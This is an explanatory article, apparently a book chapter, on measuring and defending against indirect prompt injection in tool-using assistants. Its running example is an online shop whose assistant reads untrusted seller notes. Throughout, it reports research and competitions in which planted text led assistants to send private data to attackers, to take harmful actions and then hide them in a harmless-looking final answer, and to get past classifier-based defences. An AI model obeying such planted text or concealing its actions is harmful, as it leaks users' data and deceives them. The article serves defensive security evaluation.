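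In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an instruction planted in a web page made an assistant contact an attacker's server. They asked an assistant built on Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise the page. The assistant's context also held private data. Everything ran on local machines, including a server that played the attacker's role and recorded each request it received. Across 16 variations with 30 runs each, the assistant contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless.

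The assistant never contacted the server in 120 control runs with clean pages, so an outbound request is a clear signal in this set-up. The false-alarm rate could still be above zero, since a true rate of 2.5% would produce no requests in 120 runs about 5% of the time.

The 88.1% isn't an estimate of the shop's risk. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy, with private data in plain view and almost no safety instructions, and they tested only one small model. Their method of measurement is easier for the shop to reuse. The shop can connect its email tool to a test mail server that accepts messages to any address and delivers none of them, then search those messages for Hanne's invented details.

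The search matters because a request may contain no private data. In one of the 16 variations, the assistant contacted the server in 29 of 30 runs but included private data in its first request in only 28. A useful record therefore has separate entries for whether the model produced a tool call, whether the call ran and whether it contained private data.

Changes in a simulated workplace are also good evidence, but the scoring code can be wrong in either direction. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) checked AgentDojo's reported successes by hand and found some in which a policy had already blocked the tool call. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the opposite error, where the forbidden call ran but AgentDojo didn't count it because the data the attacker wanted wasn't in the context yet.

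The usefulness scores have similar problems. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found tasks in which the planted text had overwritten information the assistant needed, such as the amount on a bill. In another task, the assistant had to message a colleague, and the code marked the task as failed if the colleague received two messages. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's usefulness score under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

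### Filtering tool outputs before the model reads them

Removing unneeded fields from the order record works well for structured data such as Hanne's phone number. But the seller's note is free text and may contain the information Hanne asked about.

For free text, Bhagwatkar and colleagues use a second language model called the Sanitizer. It receives the user's request and the tool output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. The main model receives only the rewritten version. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to 0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.0% to 74.1%.

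They also tested the Minimizer, a filter that removes unnecessary private data from a tool call before the call runs. It only reduced the attack success rate to 18.2%, since many of the attacks in AgentDojo don't involve stealing data. It also removed some values needed for the task.

The Sanitizer's 0% attack success rate applies to AgentDojo's standard attacks. The same team then attacked the filter in the Slack workplace with better-disguised instructions, followed by an attacking model that revised its attempts over ten rounds, and the rate rose to 30%. Attackers can fool the Sanitizer, as they can other filters built on a language model. It has no tools, so the worst it can do is let a malicious note through or corrupt a harmless one, but the shop still needs a later check.

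### Limiting where data can go

Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Adding an instruction to treat web content as data reduced the share of runs with an outbound request from 100% to 66.7%. Labelling the outside content made no difference. With both measures, the assistant still contacted the server in 56.7% of runs.

An allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, blocked every request. The model still tried to contact the server in all 30 runs, so it was as badly misled as before. The tests of filters that inspect the content of a request are less convincing. No data left with a filter that blocks random-looking strings, such as passwords, but this is weak evidence that the filter works because the model made no attempt in any of those 30 runs. The filter acts only after the model has written a request, so it can't easily explain the lack of attempts.

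The shop can't list permitted email domains, because its customers may use any email provider. Its rule that the recipient must match the address on the customer's account serves the same purpose. Code can fill in that address so that the model never chooses it. The rule fails if the assistant can change the address on the account, so the customer should have to confirm any such change separately.

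Data can also leave to a permitted destination. The courier has to receive messages about Hanne's parcel, and an allowlist won't stop one from including what she paid. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers may also take over a legitimate site or use one that forwards requests elsewhere.

### Withholding tools

A model can't send Hanne's details by email if it has no email tool. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, called a tool filter. Before the assistant reads any outside text, the model selects the tools it will need for the user's request, and the software withholds the rest. The filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It works well because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. It doesn't help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17%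 of the cases. This would happen, for example, if Hanne asked for a confirmation by email.

The software can also withdraw tools during the task. In the shop, it could remove the general email tool as soon as a customer's record enters the context. Costa and colleagues tested a similar rule, triggered by untrusted text instead of private data. Once the assistant had read such text, the software denied most actions with real consequences. No attack they judged genuine succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in the bank and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack workplace. It did not fall in the travel agency, because the rules still allowed most of the tools there.

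The shop could avoid much of that loss by adding a second, narrower tool, in which code writes the confirmation email from a fixed template and sends it to the address on the account. The assistant can keep this tool after losing the general one.

### Following private data to an outgoing email

Withdrawing a tool stops harmless emails along with harmful ones. Information-flow control is more selective. It labels each piece of data, keeps the labels when data is combined, and checks them before a tool call runs.

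Costa and colleagues use one label for who may read the data and another for whether it is trusted. If a text draws on two sources x and y, its labels are

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trusted(x and y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

A combined text may therefore go only to people who could have read both parts, and a single untrusted part makes the whole untrusted. In the shop, the labels could look like this:

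| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanne's question | Hanne, shop | Yes |
| Hanne's phone number | Hanne, shop | Yes |
| Seller's note | Hanne, shop, seller | No |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Hanne, shop | No |

Now suppose the note contains an instruction to send Hanne's details to an outside address:

1. Hanne asks when her dish will arrive, and the assistant looks up her order.
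2. The software labels each field of the order record as it comes back.
3. The model reads the record. From then on, everything it writes carries the labels in the last row of the table.
4. The model follows the note and requests an email containing Hanne's phone number, addressed to the outsider.
5. Before the email tool runs, a policy check compares the recipients with the readers. The rule is recipients ⊆ readers, meaning that everyone who would receive the text must be allowed to read it. The outsider is not in the set {Hanne, shop}, so the software denies the call.
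6. The software logs the recipient, the labels and the denial, and tells the model that the call failed. The model can still answer Hanne's question.

The software did not have to recognise the note as an attack. The same rule stops the accidental leak, where the model copies Hanne's phone number into a message to the seller. Even a perfect injection detector would let that message through, because it contains no injected instruction.

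The readers rule doesn't protect refunds, and it doesn't stop the note from causing the assistant to send Hanne a misleading email, since she may read everything in the email. Costa and colleagues therefore have a second rule, which allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. After step 3, this rule would block even a refund that Hanne had requested herself, because the note is already in the context. For emails, the software can accept a call that satisfies either rule. If Hanne asks the assistant to forward her delivery date to her brother before it has read any untrusted text, the second rule allows the email because the decision was hers.

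### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al.) are both designed to keep the note out of the main model's context so that fewer legitimate actions fail.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model in CaMeL reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a separate model without tools extracts the value, and the interpreter stores it with labels for where it came from and who may read it. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on those labels. The seller's note can affect the value the second model extracts, but it can't add an email to the program.

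FIDES lets the main model decide each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted content, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can use that name to pass the content to another tool without reading it. If it needs to know something about the content, it can ask an isolated model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether a note mentions a delay. A yes or no gives an attacker very little room for an instruction, so a policy may still allow a refund after the main model sees the answer. The main model can also read the content itself, but then its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer take the actions described above.

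Both designs guarantee that a tool call either satisfies the policy or doesn't run. This is stronger than a low attack success rate, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is. It does depend on several assumptions:

- The labels and policies are correct. If the shop labels sellers' notes as trusted, nothing stops them.
- The user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Derek asking directly for Hanne's order falls outside the guarantee, so the shop still needs its ownership check.
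- Every route out of the system passes through the check.

The guarantee in FIDES also covers only direct copying. Suppose the assistant contacts a courier's insurance service only for orders above €500. The message may contain no price, but the courier can infer from receiving it that the order was above €500. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would rule out almost any outside call after the assistant has read private data. Neither design ensures that an answer is true. For example, a note could get the isolated model to report the wrong delivery date without breaking any rule about where data may go.

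### What the guarantees cost

With policies switched on, FIDES reduced the number of genuine successful attacks on AgentDojo from 152 to 0. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant with the same checks. However, averaged over the four workplaces, GPT-4o completed only 50% of ordinary tasks with FIDES, compared with 84% without protection. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the envelopes better and raised the share of tasks FIDES completed in the travel agency from 41% to 68%.

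CaMeL's effect on ordinary tasks is harder to measure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce its results completely, quote a published figure of 53.6% of ordinary tasks completed. Ma and Schmid (2026) tested an adapted version in *SecureClaw*, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Differences in models, prompts and adaptations probably explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating assistants, points to one such difference. The planning model has to write code that reads a tool's output before it has seen any, so CaMeL does badly unless somebody documents the format of every tool's output in advance, which would take an afternoon for the shop's three tools.

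Protection also takes time and computing power. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected assistant. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the CaMeL and FIDES designs to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. CaMeL added 1.88 times the tokens of the unprotected assistant, and FIDES added 29.6 times, because FIDES sends the whole history to the planning model at every step.

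Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. An unprotected assistant completes more tasks partly because nobody asks it to stop for approval, whereas a real company would want a person to approve its payments. They propose the measure

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human approvals / all tasks

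With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary assistant that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any help (k = 0). FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, completed 59.1%.

Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can choose a plan they allow. It can also have a person approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If Hanne's supplier sends the shop an email with ten jobs in it, one approval of the email replaces ten approvals of individual actions. But a person who approves the email without reading it also approves any instruction hidden among the jobs. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals on the assumption that people judge them correctly, which is optimistic when someone has already handled dozens of requests that day.

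Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw keeps private data away from the model. A trusted program stores the original record and gives the model a reference number with a short summary. When the model proposes an email, a policy approves that exact request, and a separate program checks the approval, looks up the data and sends the email. If the recipient changes after the approval, the email doesn't go out. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and completed tasks fell from 68 to 59 of 97.

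SecureClaw also gives evidence that checking outgoing actions isn't enough when several assistants work together. When Ma and Schmid switched off the reference numbers but kept the approval of actions, private data leaked into messages between assistants in about 21% of the 24 attacked cases, compared with none when both protections were on. In a larger test, private data still leaked in 16 of 496 attacked cases, 15 of them through the final answer. The summaries release some information on purpose, and the software has to know beforehand which fields are private.

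### Injection detectors and their false alarms

An injection detector is a classifier that reads a tool output and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. It is the easiest of these defences to add because it needs no labels and no new design. Depending on the product, a positive result may block the text, stop the task or send an alert.

The table compares a detector with the other responses on AgentDojo. Each arrow runs from the unprotected assistant to the protected one.

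| Response | Results from | Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 8.0% | 83.0% → 41.5% |
| Tool filter | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 6.8% | 83.0% → 73.1% |
| Sanitizer | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50% |
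| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid | GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |

The detector did worst on both counts among the three defences that Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues had already blamed false alarms for its effect on ordinary tasks. Their version checks every tool output and stops the assistant when it finds something, so the errors add up over a task. If f is the chance of a false alarm on one harmless output, and errors are independent, a task with m outputs survives with probability

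(1 − f)^m

AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 steps on average. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 18% per output would stop half of these tasks, and three-quarters of tasks twice as long.

On τ-bench, a customer-service test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detector prevented every attack but reduced the share of tasks the assistant completed from 51.7% to 6.9%. A buyer who looked only at the attack success rate would have missed this drop.

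Attacks are hard to detect partly because harmless text is also full of instructions. For example, a seller may write that the customer should choose a new delivery slot, and Hanne needs to know that. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes helpful instructions like this in all 60 of its tasks. Two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, had such trouble telling them from attacks that the assistant completed almost no tasks. Another, PromptGuard2, let too many attacks through.

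Detectors can do better as one layer among several. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters its browser assistant's context and changes the model's behaviour when a classifier flags something. It tested this with an attacker who had 100 attempts per environment and combined techniques known to work. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have replaced, had an attack success rate of 8.0% without the safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. These figures come from Anthropic's own browser test, so they don't belong in the table above, and they don't include a false-alarm rate. Anthropic describes a rate of 1% as a meaningful risk.

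For the shop, a detector is probably more useful for alerting than for blocking. If it flags a seller's note, the assistant can keep working without the email tool while a member of staff reads the note. A false alarm then takes a minute of staff time, and Hanne still gets her delivery date.

### What fixed benchmarks can't show

The Sanitizer's rise from 0% to 30% shows how much a result can depend on the attacks in the test. Designers of a defence can study the attacks in a fixed benchmark in advance. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to be extended with new attacks, and CAISI has done so. The problem is smaller for rules in ordinary code, such as a check that the recipient matches the account, because rewording the note doesn't change the recipient.

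AgentDojo's tasks also suit defences that plan ahead. By Li and colleagues' count, the assistant has to change its plan after reading something in only 6 of the 97 tasks. Their own tasks all require this and take 7.1 steps on average. CaMeL and the tool filter, which fix their choices at the start, were much less useful on those tasks. Progent also did worse, because accurate permissions are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that almost every defence they tested either lets through too many attacks or blocks too much legitimate work. The shop's tasks are probably somewhere in between. A delivery question rarely needs a new plan, but a complaint about a broken dish might lead to a refund, a replacement or a call to the courier, depending on what the order record contains.

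A benchmark also can't test a channel that it doesn't simulate. AgentDojo records changes to mailboxes and bank accounts, but some real products have leaked data through the way they display an answer.

AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so for the FIDES experiment Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A shop won't know in advance which fields attackers will use. This is a reasonable test of whether the policies work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would get them wrong. The shop might label the seller's note as untrusted and forget that sellers also choose their own shop names, which appear in the same record. To find such gaps, it could ask somebody who hasn't seen the labels to decide where to plant the test instructions.

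## Red-team campaigns with attackers who adapt

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 200 sellers' notes with planted instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in 20 of them. The developers reword the system prompt, add a detector and rerun the test, and the assistant follows none. That result is accurate for those 200 notes but may not hold for new ones, because the developers tuned the assistant to the notes they had, and a real attacker who sees one note fail will write another.

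A fixed test set therefore tends to overstate security, and the error grows as the set ages, because nobody wrote the old attacks for the current model or its defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. In a red-team campaign, people or programs attack the system, see what failed and try something else, which is closer to what the shop would face.

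### The same model at 11% and at 81%

CAISI measured this error on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model is long out of date, so the results don't describe current models, but they show how large the error can be. In AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, the model resisted known attacks much better than the version before it. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of cases.

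CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model. They used a random subset of the tasks in the office workplace to develop the attacks and measured success on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks they had practised on. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which the team hadn't used for development. An attacker who has practised on another company's assistant might therefore do well against the shop's.

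### Why 25 attempts reached 80% and not 100%

CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks. It chose five attacker goals, ranging from sending an outsider a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each goal, the average success rate rose to 80%.

The repeated-attempt formula predicts something else. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the chance of at least one success in 25 would be

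1 − 0.43^25 ≈ 0.9999999993

Fewer than one series in a billion would fail throughout, whereas about one in five did.

The likely reason is that the goals were not equally hard. CAISI found that some succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. The following rates are invented, but they reproduce both of its averages:

| Goal | Success in one attempt | Success within 25 attempts |
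|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 100% |
| C | 70% | 100% |
| D | 45% | 100% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Repetition makes goal D a near certainty and does nothing for goal E. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of success for goal i,

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − average of pᵢ)^k

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every goal is equally hard. When goals differ in difficulty, putting an average into the formula overestimates how many goals an attacker reaches by repeating the same attack. An attacker who adapts raises the pᵢ, which pushes the estimate towards being too low. The average alone is not enough to tell which error is larger.

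An average also gives a harmless email and a stolen file equal weight. CAISI's file-theft goal had a low success rate, but a single success would do far more damage than many harmless emails. The shop should report a separate rate for each outcome it wants to prevent, such as a refund to the wrong account or an email that sends Hanne's address to a stranger.

### Two public competitions

A competition with prize money attracts hundreds of red-teamers, far more than the few a company can hire. In the Agent Red Teaming competition, which Zou, Lin and colleagues describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts (a little over 3%) succeeded. The competition covered assistants that call tools, but not agents that write software or operate a computer through its screen.

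Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition that covered all three kinds and concentrated on indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan hosted it for three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary user task, one place where an outsider could insert text, and a harmful action that participants had to provoke. Participants planted text there, watched what the assistant did, and could revise the text as often as they liked before asking for a verdict.

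An attack usually counted as a success only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. In the shop, the assistant would have to email Hanne's details to an outsider and then give her a normal answer about her casserole dish.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants broke every model:

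| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Opus 4.5's low attack success rate is based on about 12,000 attempts, but 13 of the 37 scored scenarios had at least one successful attack (the organisers excluded four scenarios from a trial round). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 37 did. An attacker who needs only one success will care more about how many scenarios had a successful attack than about the share of attempts that succeeded.

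The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, presumably mostly the promising ones. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted.

The rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the model hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. A refund to the wrong account costs the shop money whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the shop should use the higher figures.

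### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that collects its test attacks from a weak, cheap model will therefore overestimate the safety of a strong one.

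One family of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers could reuse such a text against products they know little about. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that these attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. CAISI helped with the analysis methods.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. The correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. Several developers were involved in the competition, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it. The organisers reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants, and most models had a similar number of attackers.

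Participants had advantages that the shop's attackers would lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to provoke. The organisers also asked developers to switch off filters around the models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn.

A better attacker can exceed that bound. OpenAI ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an internal copy of the competition and found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The humans may have scored lower partly because they had less time to attack GPT-5.1, which joined the competition late, but 13% would still have been a poor estimate of how many scenarios could be broken.

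The competition also allowed only one turn, and longer conversations can be much more dangerous. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in scenarios with several turns. Jailbreaks are a different attack from a seller's note, but Derek could be just as persistent in the chat.

### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. It can then show that a model hasn't become much worse, but not which of two models is better or how either would do against a new attack.

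Both Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped injection tests for this reason. Anthropic no longer reports the benchmark built from the Agent Red Teaming competition, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It announced this in its system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Sonnet 5 and repeated it in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI dropped two older tests from its card for GPT-6 Astra, one for connected services and one for search and tool calls.

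OpenAI's replacement already seems to be approaching the same limit. In automated tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated red-teamer of this kind. The results show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist attackers whose methods differ from GPT-Red's.

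### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Both companies now report results on a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from its indirect injection competitions, using attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over scenarios.

| Published by | Model | Test set | Safeguards | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
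| Anthropic, July | Claude Opus 5 | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | None added | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Whatever the public service used | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, September | Claude Opus 5 | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Misuse classifiers | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Misuse classifiers | 0.1% | 1.0% |
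| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | Not specified | – | 27.0% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | Switched on | – | 8.5% |

The misuse classifiers in the table look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology, not for injected instructions.

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20.0% to 27.0%, probably because Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, although the safeguards for Opus 5 also changed. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from July with Astra's 8.5% from September would therefore exaggerate the difference between them. The September figures for Fable 5.1 and Astra are more comparable, because the test sets are nearly the same size and both draw on competitions from the first half of 2026. Fable 5.1 still performed much better than Astra, but the two had different safeguards.

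The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same problem with averages. At 3.1% per attempt, the formula predicts a success within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20%, probably because attacks succeeded fairly easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

Another difficulty is that a model does worse on attacks that people developed against it. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. By September, Anthropic reported results only for models that hadn't been targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faced attacks designed for other models, whereas CAISI's 81% came from attacks designed for the model under test.

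The cards also report results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through repeated trials. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The rates in the next table are for models that reason in writing before they answer, a setting called thinking. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

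| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade, July | Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Shade, September | Opus 5 | 200 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, September | Opus 5 | 200 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, September | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
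| Computer use, Shade, September | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the injection safeguards are detectors that Anthropic calls probes. In the browser test, the safeguard is Anthropic's auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

The stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. This is an even larger increase than CAISI's, on a model nearly two years newer. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, because Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked, and a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well or get 200 undetected attempts at each scenario. Neither rate is therefore a good estimate of the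 risk to an ordinary user, since the weaker version had the same advantages.

A mistake in the settings can also change a result. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's rate without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction. Other changes to the test may explain some of the rise, but a company that had switched thinking off to save money would have relied on the July figure, which came from the wrong setting.

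*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Reflection's open model, for which other companies can choose their own safeguards. It lists tests with Shade and Gray Swan's injection benchmark, along with a public bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks. The 88.9% in the report's summary is the rate at which Beam refused or redirected users' harmful requests. The shop can't use that figure to judge whether Beam would follow a seller's note while helping an honest customer.

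All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so a team that upgrades can't assume that the September rates still apply.

### A safeguard that passed requests to a weaker model

The rates for Fable 5.1 in the coding tests mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a misuse classifier flags a request. Coding tasks often set off the cybersecurity classifier. With the original version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

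The stronger attacker produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was among them. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered. The two groups of requests may not be equally difficult, because the classifier decided which model answered each request and may have kept the attacks most likely to work away from Fable 5.1.

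Here, a safeguard against one risk increased another, because the fallback model was easier to mislead. Fallbacks don't always have this effect. On Gray Swan's competition benchmark, where 23% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older model, attacks succeeded about equally often against both models. The shop has a similar problem if it switches to a cheaper model at busy times. Its testers have to attack the assistant with that switch enabled and record which model answered each request.

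### Can a robust model replace checks outside it?

Some people at Anthropic regard the progress in robustness as the most important news about Opus 5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding assistant, who calls it "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder makes a stronger claim in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If a model almost never follows an injected instruction, a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for outside checks, though neither Cherny nor the article proposes removing them.

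The best evidence on this side is recent. In the July browser test, the attack success rate without extra safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for its direct successor, Opus 5. On Gray Swan's competition benchmark, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, even with 15 attempts and no injection-specific protection. Those scenarios are the closest match to the shop's assistant. Outside checks also have drawbacks that a robust model avoids, such as the drop in completed tasks under FIDES. A model can also use judgement where nobody has written a rule, such as when someone writes a note asking the assistant to give Hanne a false delivery date.

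Dziemian and colleagues argue the opposite. Because the same attacks worked across so many scenarios and models, they call for designs that limit what an assistant can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. In their competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The stronger Shade is even better evidence for their view, since it shows that a low success rate may only mean that nobody has yet trained a good enough attacker. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

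Even a very low success rate can be too high if attacks are easy to repeat. In its September card, Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, about one would succeed. A seller with a thousand orders could do the same by putting malicious text in the order notes.

In the browser tests, auto mode reduced the attack success rate from 29.7% to 0% for Claude Mythos 5, which was much easier to mislead than Opus 5. With auto mode, Mythos 5 did as well as Opus 5. These results appear to favour outside checks, but 0 successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The attacks in the September version of the test also came from work against the older Opus 4.7. If the July attacks had a similar origin, they were not designed to get past auto mode.

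Auto mode and the probes are also classifiers, so an attacker may be able to fool them. With the probes in place, the stronger Shade still had a success rate of 18.21% against Opus 5 and succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Sonnet 5 without thinking, the probes reduced the rate only from 40.30% to 37.51%. These results give little reason to rely on another classifier, but they aren't evidence against a rule in ordinary code, such as the shop's check on who receives an email.

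The evidence therefore favours enforcing rules outside the model wherever the shop can state them, as it can for refunds, recipients and the ownership of orders. A more robust model still helps, because it handles cases that have no rule and sends fewer bad tool calls to the checks. The disagreement is harder to settle for an assistant that manages someone's whole inbox, because almost any recipient might be legitimate and a strict rule would block much of the work.

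## Incidents in deployed assistants

Participants in red-team campaigns are invited to attack, so the shop can't learn from a campaign how often uninvited attackers succeed. OWASP looked for evidence on this when it prepared its 2026 list. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement, but this time the project also compared their vote with a record of past incidents.

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers then identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorise. These figures come from Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, and Invicti repeats them. OWASP's page for the list mentions only "thousands" of incidents.

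An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw in a product, and the researcher who reported the flaw may be the only person who ever used it, so the total isn't a count of successful attacks.

### Where the vote and the record disagree

| Risk | Place on the 2026 list | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Close to the vote |
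| Excessive agency | 3 | Close to the vote |
| Misinformation | 7 | Far above the vote |

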